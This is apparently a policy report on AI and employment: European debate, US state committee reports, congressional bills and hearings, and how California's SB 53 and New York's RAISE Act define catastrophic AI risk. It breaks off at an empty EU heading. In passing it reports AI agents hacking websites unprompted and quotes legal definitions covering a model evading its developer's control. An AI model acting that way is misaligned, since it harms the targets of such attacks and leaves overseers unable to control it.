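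Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties interpret a new issue through the themes they already use. Radical-right politicians talk about national strength, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind other countries, all of which are arguments for adopting AI quickly. Stronger unions and workplace regulation fit less easily into their programmes. These politicians can also appeal to insecure workers by talking about immigration or betrayal by elites, without mentioning AI.

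In the United States, the workers most exposed to AI may tend to vote Democratic, which might weaken the pressure on Republicans to talk about AI and work. Brookings found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, a pattern it attributes to the kinds of jobs people do there. The same explanation does not seem to apply to the radical right in Europe. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used survey data from 26 European countries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. These parties therefore appear to have exposed voters whose worries about AI they rarely raise.

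American Republicans also have a credibility problem. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that the Trump administration has allied itself so publicly with technology executives that it would struggle to turn against them. This may be true of Republicans in office, but the similarity between the radical right and mainstream conservatives holds across many countries, so the explanation based on familiar themes is more convincing. That explanation also implies that the position could change if a politician presented AI as something a wealthy elite was imposing on the nation's workers. Steve Bannon's comments to Axios in 2025 were a step toward this framing.

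### Why compensation is rare

Political scientists who study automation have generally expected compensation to dominate the debate, because people who lose work want their income protected. Chueri and Törnberg tentatively suggest that compensation is absent from the debate because AI may not yet have harmed a large and stable group of people. Until such a group exists, parties argue about whether to speed up or restrain the technology.

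The timing makes this plausible. It is reasonable to discuss prevention before a loss and compensation after it, and the speeches about threats mostly lead to calls for regulation. Young people whom firms never hired may already have lost out, but they are not an organised group.

In the OECD's 2024 Risks That Matter survey, which covered 27 countries, about 35 percent of respondents thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. They were only slightly more likely than other respondents to want better unemployment benefits, but about 60 percent of them wanted robot taxes, compared with 47 percent of the others. They may want governments to protect their jobs more than their incomes. If so, that could help explain why legislators say so little about compensation, along with the small number of people harmed so far.

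Most of these countries also have unemployment insurance. Someone who loses a job to AI can generally claim the same benefits as someone who loses it to foreign competition, so a legislator can argue for higher benefits without mentioning AI, and Chueri and Törnberg's search would not find the speech. OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) supports this explanation. It reviewed measures in the G7 countries, the European Union and parts of Latin America, and found that governments mostly deal with AI's effects on work through existing labour policy. Policies aimed specifically at AI were most developed for skills and adoption, which the speeches also tended to emphasize. But if existing benefits were the whole explanation, legislators in countries with weak benefits should talk about compensation much more than others do, yet compensation was a marginal topic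 almost everywhere.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of western Europe, notes that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their pay and prospects. It argues that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it. This is compatible with the OECD survey, which measured fear of being replaced rather than exposure. If this argument is right, calls for compensation will grow only when workers' expectations change, however many jobs AI could in principle do.

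Industry influence is a less convincing explanation for the lack of speeches. Companies may be able to keep a tax on AI from reaching a vote, but they can do little to stop an opposition member from proposing one in a speech. Radical-left legislators, who have few ties to technology companies and describe AI as a threat in nine out of ten speeches, also call for regulation much more often than compensation. Timing and existing benefits together seem the best explanation. If timing is the main reason, as in Chueri and Törnberg's account, rising layoffs would lead legislators to start asking for help for AI's victims in particular, whereas if existing benefits are the main reason, legislators would debate unemployment insurance in general.

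### Committees, upper houses and the months after April 2026

The speeches come mainly from full sittings of lower houses. They exclude committee work such as the French round table of April 2026, where legislators could question economists at length. They also exclude most of what senators say, so the study largely misses Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders, two of the American politicians most prominent on the subject. Committee members are not necessarily more alarmed. In September, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2026) adopted a draft resolution describing AI's effect on employment as difficult to assess and likely to be mixed.

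Attention to AI then rose sharply in Britain. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "it is unbelievable how the salience of this issue has changed" during his four months in office, according to *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026). He had needed persuading to appoint a cabinet minister for AI and was now relieved that he had.

Speeches about AI and work could have become more common in late 2026 while making up a smaller share of all speeches about AI, because politicians were also paying attention to other risks. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that the session began with a discussion of an attack on the computers of the department that pays benefits, which Burnham said had involved AI tools. The main announcement in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, was that humans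 must always keep control of AI systems. Liz Kendall, the former cabinet minister responsible for AI, objected that day that jobs were "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern". Freedman adds that a recent report on youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, another former minister, assumed that plenty of jobs would be available and had no plan in case AI reduced their number.

### Reports by US state committees

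When *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) was written, 31 US states had set up committees or task forces on AI, and 18 of these had published reports. The study analysed all 18, most of which date from 2023 or 2024. The reports record which benefits and dangers officials considered before deciding whether to legislate. The US Congress has held separate hearings and considered its own bills.

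The researchers identified nine areas, including health, education, and the workforce and economy. For each area in each report, they scored the discussion of benefits and of risks separately: 0 if it was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantial treatment. Benefits and risks could each total up to 36 in an area. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. In health, benefits scored 23 and risks 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. The gap between benefits and risks was too consistent across the areas to be due to chance.

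Some of this gap reflects the committees' instructions. Eleven reports gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI, and ten mentioned improving government services. These aims led the committees to look for uses for AI. The most common aim was responsible governance, in 15 reports, so the committees did care about harm, but they tended to describe risks briefly and in general terms.

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with the research documents behind the MIT AI Risk Repository. Inequality and worsening jobs appeared in 44 percent of the reports and 41 percent of the documents. Concentration of power and unfair sharing of AI's benefits appeared in 17 percent of the reports (3 of 18) and 41 percent of the documents, but with so few reports, the difference was not statistically significant. No report mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, though 48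 percent of the documents did. State officials, like journalists, gave more attention to jobs than to rogue AI. The comparison with the repository is somewhat unfair to the committees, because its documents were written specifically to classify risks.

The committees most often recommended education, from school lessons about AI to retraining for workers. Wisconsin's task force, which focused on the workforce, also wanted workers to have "a seat at the table" when officials made decisions about AI. Other committees mainly recommended further study, and Vermont's advised against new state regulations of AI. The committees rarely mentioned slowing or refusing adoption in their reports, and New Jersey's argued that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay".

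Companies had many more chances than workers to influence these discussions. Of 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, including Microsoft, 11 from universities and only 3 from civic groups. Across the states, committees heard less from labour organisations and community groups than from business and government. Committees had good reason to invite companies, which know a great deal about AI, but their larger presence meant that fewer participants had a direct interest in asking who would lose out if the technology worked as promised. The researchers worked from the published reports and did not interview committee members, so the study cannot show whether there were any non-decisions, such as proposals that a committee dropped before publication.

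## How the US Congress has responded to AI job loss

Members of the US Congress have discussed AI's effect on jobs since 2023. At first they mostly proposed studies and training, but by the autumn of 2026 they had also proposed taxes on AI companies and a full year of unemployment benefits. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and none appears to have reached a vote in either chamber.

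### Hearings, forums and a roadmap

In May 2023, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, called the effect on jobs "my biggest nightmare in the long term" and asked Altman about his own. Altman replied that AI would significantly affect jobs but that much better ones would follow. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, said that Altman had avoided naming his worst fear, which was probably not unemployment. Altman then spoke about AI's dangers more generally, saying he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

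This was the first of six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, and none was mainly about employment in general. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony, from 21 people, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that industry witnesses told stories about technology and progress that made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others seem impractical or even anti-American. Leach compares this to the debate over the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed with public money. The harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 farm jobs, but many people dismissed its critics as opponents of progress.

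Leach's explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the subcommittee neglected employment because it covers privacy, technology and the law, and another Senate committee handles labour. A thematic reading of testimony also can't show that different witnesses would have led senators to different conclusions. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for AI legislation that covered licensing, legal liability, national security, transparency and the protection of children, but had no section on job loss.

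Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, held nine private forums on AI between September and December 2023, one of them about the workforce. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap based on the forums. They called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development but named no sum for displaced workers. They encouraged Senate committees to consider laws on training and to explore what to do if AI displaced people on a large scale. The roadmap put job loss on the policy agenda as one of dozens of subjects, with no bill or deadline.

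### The estimate of nearly 100 million jobs

In October 2025, staff for Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate committee that handles labour, estimated in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, or roughly three-fifths of the total. Republicans had won control of both chambers in November 2024, so Sanders could not schedule a vote on the report.

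Senator Sanders's staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to analyse the federal government's descriptions of occupations across the economy and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. The predicted losses included 89 percent of fast-food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accounting jobs and 47 percent of truck-driving jobs. The 20 occupations with the largest losses accounted for about 32 million of the jobs lost, a third of the total. The staff acknowledged that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and called the outcome one potential future.

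Asking a language model about tasks can be reasonable. "GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, used a similar method but also compared the model's ratings of tasks with ratings by people. The paper measured exposure and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. A company replaces a worker only if AI does the tasks well enough, costs less, and can work without the person who used to check the results. The estimate of 100 million also leaves out new jobs that AI might create and extra sales from lower prices.

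Some of the results are hard to believe. ChatGPT's predictions were that AI and automation could replace 40 percent of registered nurses and 40 percent of home health aides, whose work includes lifting, washing and dressing people. Replacing that many within ten years would require capable, affordable robots, and a chatbot is not an especially good source on when those will exist. The report also gives exact job losses, such as 3,310,372 in fast food, which are far more precise than the method allows. At most, the exercise supports a rough ranking of occupations by how many of their tasks a language model rates as automatable.

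Such numbers have been misread before. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many journalists and politicians treated the figure as a forecast of job losses, which Frey and Osborne had not tried to make. US employment has since grown by more than 20 million.

In an article on a later bill, the trade publication MeriTalk also repeated the Sanders figure without its qualifications. It wrote that "recent projections" put job losses at about 100 million, affecting fast-food workers, accountants and truck drivers. It did not say in that sentence that a chatbot had produced the projection, or that the staff who published it had called it only one possibility.

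The staff proposed nine remedies, most of which Sanders had supported long before ChatGPT existed. They included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a ban on stock buybacks, guaranteed pensions, paid family leave, and seats for workers on company boards. Only one, a tax on robots, was specifically about automation. In Kingdon's terms, Sanders had his proposals ready in October 2025, but no policy window was open for enacting them. The report drew attention to the issue but did not bring any of the remedies closer to a vote.

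### Six bills about data and training

Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI's effects on work between mid-March 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training. None would raise unemployment benefits or tax AI companies.

The AI Workforce Training Act, sponsored by the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists machine learning, AI ethics and writing instructions for chatbots among the subjects covered. To claim the full $2,500, a company would have to spend about $8,300 on one person, and it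 would presumably do so only for someone it meant to keep. The credit is therefore closer to helping employees work with AI than to compensating people who have lost their jobs.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025. The bill is mainly about measurement. It would create an AI research hub at the Labor Department, add questions on AI to federal surveys, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Two government science agencies would also run prize competitions, one for tests of which tasks AI can automate and the other for accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effect on jobs. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) puts the budget for the first competition at $7 million over five years, which is very little by federal standards.

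GovAI also lists the Workforce of the Future Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act. The two remaining bills, one on layoff reporting and one on a national commission, had sponsors from both parties and show most clearly what Congress hoped to learn.

On 5 November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, they would have to count layoffs, new hires, retrained workers and unfilled posts only where AI was "substantially" responsible. The department would publish the totals on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website, send summaries to Congress, and analyse twice a year whether AI was adding or removing jobs overall.

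PC Gamer, a video-games magazine, quoted Warner's argument that "good policy starts with good data". Hawley gave a more alarming reason when he announced the bill, citing projections that AI could drive unemployment as high as 20 percent within five years, ESG Dive reported. That figure matches the upper end of the forecast Amodei had given Axios in May, so a warning in the press had become part of the case for a bill within six months. But the bill would only count the unemployed, and Hawley did not propose a way to support them if unemployment rose that high.

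The Economy of the Future Commission Act would create a commission of experts and legislators, which would have seven months to report on AI's projected effects on jobs and the economy, and 13 months to recommend legislation. It would also examine education, the government's own use of AI, and American competitiveness. Warner introduced the bill in the Senate in early 2026 with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. A month later, two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Sara Jacobs, introduced a matching bill in the House. Jacobs said young people were "absolutely terrified" that AI would take their jobs, and wanted to know whether they were right to be. Obernolte emphasised American leadership in innovation.

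A 13-month deadline is fairly short for a commission, but if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the recommendations would not have arrived until early 2028. By then, most of the period in Citrini's scenario would have passed, along with nearly three of the five years Amodei described. A commission therefore risks reporting after the harm has begun or, like the automation commission of the 1960s, after Congress has stopped worrying about it.

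### Attributing layoffs to AI

The reporting bill depends on employers knowing why they cut jobs and being willing to tell the government. Suppose a company with 1,000 support staff buys an AI system, loses a large customer in the same quarter, and dismisses 300 people. If managers would have dismissed 200 anyway, AI accounts for 100. But nobody observes what would have happened without the AI system, so two honest managers could give different answers, and the word "substantially" is little help in deciding between them.

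Companies also have reasons to misstate AI's role in layoffs, according to the Legis1 summary of a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. An employer may blame AI because it sounds more modern than falling sales and draws less scrutiny. Another may play down AI to avoid alarming its remaining staff or to avoid a future tax on automation. Basing such a tax on companies' reports would give them more reason to play down AI, which could undermine both the accuracy of the reports and the tax.

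Employers have so far given different answers about AI's role in layoffs depending on who asks. In 2025, American employers cited AI for roughly 55,000 announced job cuts, about 5 percent of the total counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But when New York State added a question about automation to its compulsory layoff notices in March 2025, no employer ticked the box in the first months. The notices and the announcements covered different companies, but it is hard to believe that automation played no part in any of the New York layoffs.

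Politicians can also overstate what layoff figures show. *The Role of AI in Workforce Reductions* (2025), from the office of the North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, cites Challenger's count of 153,074 announced cuts in October 2025 and calls it the highest monthly total since 2003. It was the highest total for any October since 2003, but employers had announced about 275,000 cuts that March, most of them in the federal government. The October total also includes cuts made for any reason, so it isn't by itself evidence of job loss from AI.

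Compulsory reports would still have some value. A company would face questions if it told investors that AI had replaced 2,000 people but told the government it had replaced none. Changes in the reported numbers could be informative even if the totals were wrong, as long as companies' incentives stayed about the same. The most useful category in Hawley and Warner's bill might be unfilled positions, since firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. But these are also the hardest to count, because a company that never creates a position has no vacancy to report.

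Statisticians can avoid judging companies' motives by comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't. On 29 July 2026, Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should link firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. It could then check whether the firms that adopt AI employ fewer people. Palagashvili also suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. These comparisons also have flaws, since growing companies may be more likely to buy AI.

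### Demands for more than data

Palagashvili was speaking at a hearing on AI and the workforce before the Senate subcommittee on employment, which Banks chairs. Banks and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, used the hearing to promote the PREPARE Act, which they both sponsor. Most of the experts played down the risk of mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, thought the greater danger was the loss of the early jobs in which people learn a career. Justin Heck, a labour researcher, warned that a company could save money by automating the demanding parts of a job and later find that nobody had learned enough to become a manager.

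*AI and the American Workforce: Evidence, Measurement Gaps, and a Path Forward* (Palagashvili, 2026) is the written version of this testimony, and its subtitle describes the hearing fairly well. Congress held a hearing specifically on AI and work, with a bill under discussion, so the issue was firmly on the policy agenda. But the bill offered no money to people who lost their jobs.

Unions and their allies had already asked for more. In spring 2026, 40 organisations, including the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wrote to Congress to complain that the Senate had not considered comprehensive AI legislation in the nearly two years since the roadmap (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). They welcomed the bills on labour data but wanted federal law to protect workers against discrimination, surveillance and economic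 insecurity, while leaving states free to do more. They did not ask for higher unemployment benefits. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, did so in October in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, which argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

Legislators proposed several remedies of this kind between June and October. Their supporters were almost all Democrats or allies of the Democrats, whereas Republicans had joined four of the earlier efforts:

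| Bill | First published | Main measure | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Quarterly reports on AI layoffs and hiring | Both parties |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | Better labour statistics and forecasts | Both parties |
| AI Workforce Training Act | By March 2026 | Tax credit for employers | Both parties |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | By March 2026 | Recommendations within 13 months | Both parties, in both chambers |
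| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | June 2026 | Public ownership of half of large AI companies | Sanders alone |
| H.R. 10044 | Summer 2026 | AI tax that rises with unemployment | Three House Democrats |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Taxes on technology companies for a worker fund | Kelly alone |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Higher and longer unemployment benefits | Four Senate Democrats |

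Sanders proposed the most far-reaching bill, in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The government would then own half of each company. It would pay dividends to the public and could spend the rest on health care, education and housing. Unlike most of the proposals, this one deals directly with the concentration of wealth and would pay out even if nobody lost a job. However, the dividends would depend on AI companies making large profits, and the public's shares would lose value in a financial crash that began with AI.

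The House bill that Greg Casar introduced with Foushee and Jacobs would create a tax similar to the one he had proposed in *The American Prospect*. Companies would pay either 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. Those rates would apply when unemployment is 5 percent or lower and would increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

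Like Amodei's token tax, this tax may raise too little. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion, enough to employ 50,000 people at $60,000 each. Employing a million people would take $60 billion, or 60 percent of that revenue. If AI were replacing millions of workers, AI companies' revenue would probably be much larger, and the tax might raise enough. But the rate rises with unemployment from any cause, so if an AI crash put people out of work, the tax on AI companies would go up just as their revenue was falling.

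### Kelly's fund

Senator Mark Kelly published a plan for AI in September 2025 and introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. His announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), presents the bill as a way for the companies benefiting most from AI to invest in workers. Three new taxes, on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits", would supply an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion of public money and later repay it. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks and finance training, small businesses and work placements.

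The plan is hard to judge because Kelly's office did not immediately give Roll Call an estimate of what the taxes would raise. The initial $30 billion would be generous in an ordinary year, when American states spend close to that amount on unemployment benefits. But at 10 percent unemployment, 17 million people would be out of work, and it would come to less than $1,800 each. The work placements may matter more for the young people Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, since those who have never had a job have no previous wage for the government to replace.

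The tax on AI use also has a technical problem. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, pointed out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes holds around 1,700 words of plain text, while a high-quality picture can take up several thousand kilobytes. A company might therefore owe hundreds of times as much for generating a picture as for generating a legal memo, although the memo may have used more computing power and replaced more expensive labour. Congress could fix this fairly easily, but the mistake shows how hard it is to find a taxable quantity that corresponds to lost work.

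In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Kelly's office published endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, two large unions, and from Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also welcomed the bill. The day after Kelly introduced it, the bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate.

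### Wyden's 52 weeks

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, instead based his proposal on the existing unemployment insurance system. States run this system and set most of its terms. Florida, for example, pays at most $275 a week, and for as little as 12 weeks when its unemployment rate is low. Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026, with Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls the text a draft, although some news outlets reported that the senators had introduced it.

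The draft bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits by January 2028. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, as Blake (2026) explains in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, reaching that threshold would take about 7.7 million more unemployed people. Because the extension would be automatic, Congress would not have to agree on one during a crisis, as it did repeatedly after 2008. Longer benefits would slow the fall in spending that drives Citrini's scenario, though they would not stop companies from replacing workers.

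The U.S. Senate's draft text of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) also sets a formula for the weekly payment. States would pay 75 percent of a person's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, or $800 if the average is $1,200. With an $800 maximum, someone who earned $13,000 in their best quarter, or $1,000 a week, would get $750 a week. Someone on $180,000 a year, like the product manager in Citrini's story, would get $800 a week, or 23 percent of their pay, so the people in that story whose mortgages go bad would still lose most of their income.

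Most of Wyden's draft would help unemployed people regardless of why they lost their jobs, so officials would not have to determine whether AI was responsible. The exception is a programme of "transition wages" for people displaced by AI, who could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, and two people dismissed on the same day could receive very different help depending on how their dismissals were explained. The United States had a similar programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, which required the Labor Department to establish for each group of workers that trade was responsible. Congress let that programme lapse in 2022.

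Gig workers and others not covered by unemployment insurance would get a separate jobseeker's allowance. Wyden also published a draft tax on data centres, which would remove several of their tax breaks and help pay for assistance to workers. Much of the unemployment plan builds on a bill he had proposed before. As with Sanders's remedies, fear of AI gave an earlier proposal a new justification, but Wyden's plan fits the problem fairly closely.

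### The turn to safety in September 2026

In September, as legislators were producing detailed remedies for job loss, attention in Washington moved to other dangers of AI. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI might threaten human existence, and news spread that AI agents had hacked websites without being told to. On 23 September, the day before Kelly introduced his bill, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in every area. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

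Sanders and Casar also wrote two of the boldest proposals on AI and work, but the measures described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include no help for people who lose jobs. Sanders warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of danger to democracy and the global financial system. A pause could still protect employment by giving people more time to adapt, and so might help workers more than a training grant would. But companies could keep replacing staff with existing AI systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

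Safety bills came closest to the decision agenda that month. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test and monitor AI systems, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley also sponsored the layoff-reporting bill, but the request was for a vote on the safety bill. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections, and President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Johnson's position delayed every AI bill, so it is not good evidence of a non-decision aimed at remedies for job loss.

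Broader legislation also included a few measures on work. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, best known for its proposal to override state laws, would affect how employers manage layoffs and how closely the government monitors AI's effect on jobs, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Adding a small proposal to a large bill can be the quickest way to get the proposal passed, but its passage then depends on how disputes over the rest of the bill are resolved.

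Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for some of these ideas. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee, where he could hold a vote on his own bill. Most legislation would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Early plans for the new Congress focus on safety. Members of the House are forming a group on AI safety and innovation, and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear energy after 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

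### Prudence or delay

Congress's early preference for data is defensible. The Mercatus Center argues that legislators need to know where people use AI, for which tasks and with what results before they can judge policies on training or unemployment insurance. The evidence was mixed as of late 2026, and GovAI warns that an overreaction could waste money. Generous unemployment benefits also require taxes on employers and lead some people to take longer to find work. A legislator who supported the Warner-Hawley bill but opposed Casar's tax could reasonably say that data collected under the bill would show whether the tax was necessary.

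Critics think that waiting for data can become an excuse for inaction. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to help workers now. This argument is strongest for unemployment insurance, which is useful in any recession, and weakest for taxes on AI, which make sense only if AI does considerable harm. Waiting also leaves less time to prepare. When the pandemic began in 2020, Congress gave every unemployed person the same extra $600 a week, partly because many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Replacing such systems takes years, so governments would have to start before they knew whether AI would cause mass unemployment.

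Congress could pass some remedies while it is still gathering data. Casar's tax rate and Wyden's extra weeks both depend on the unemployment rate, so most of their effects would come only if conditions worsened. Palagashvili told the Senate that measurement should remain useful across several possible futures, and GovAI similarly suggests designing support that the government can expand as AI's effects grow. However, the unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger because it would miss a long fall in wages or a generation of graduates who gave up looking for work.

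Congress did not act on its preference for gathering data either. By March 2026 it had passed no significant law on AI and employment, PYMNTS reported, and the bipartisan data bills were apparently still waiting for a vote in December. Meanwhile, the official statistics became less reliable. Trump dismissed McEntarfer as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and a government shutdown that autumn left the country without an unemployment rate for October. Federal data were also inadequate when imports and factory automation displaced millions of workers in earlier decades, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

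Caution can explain why legislators would pass the data bills before a tax, but not why they would pass neither. General deadlock is a more likely explanation, since Congress has passed few major bipartisan laws on any subject in recent years. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The data bills cost little and have support from both parties, so if the new Congress also leaves them in committee while debating AI safety at length, it will be harder to argue that legislators are only waiting for better evidence.

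## How laws and company policies define a catastrophe

Unlike Congress, California, New York and the European Union have specified which dangers AI companies must watch for. All three require developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks that meet the law's definition of a catastrophe, and to publish and report on them. These duties do not cover other risks.

### California and New York

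California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train) will materially contribute to either of two harms. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

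- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of equity (shares) does not count as damage to property. If an AI agent hacked a retailer, which then spent $20 million on repairs while its shares lost $2 billion in value, the attack would not reach the $1 billion threshold. Money stolen from bank accounts would still count.

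Most of the law's duties depend on this definition. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who disclose such a risk. Under this definition, a company that privately expected its next model to eliminate 500,000 jobs would not have to tell the state, and an employee who leaked the forecast could not rely on SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk.

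New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally aimed to prevent "critical harm". According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, this meant an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed property worth at least $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators had agreed to amend it. Their amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the threshold of 50 people, the single-incident requirement and the three kinds of event. It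 also has a section headed "Loss of equity". Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Some comparisons of the two states, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), predate the amendments and give New York's threshold as 100 deaths.

New York's legislators kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Companies have 72 hours to report an incident. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, enforces the law, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a financial crash. From 2028, an office in that department will report every year and may recommend changes to any part of the law. California also requires a yearly review,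 but it covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of "catastrophic risk."

### The European Union

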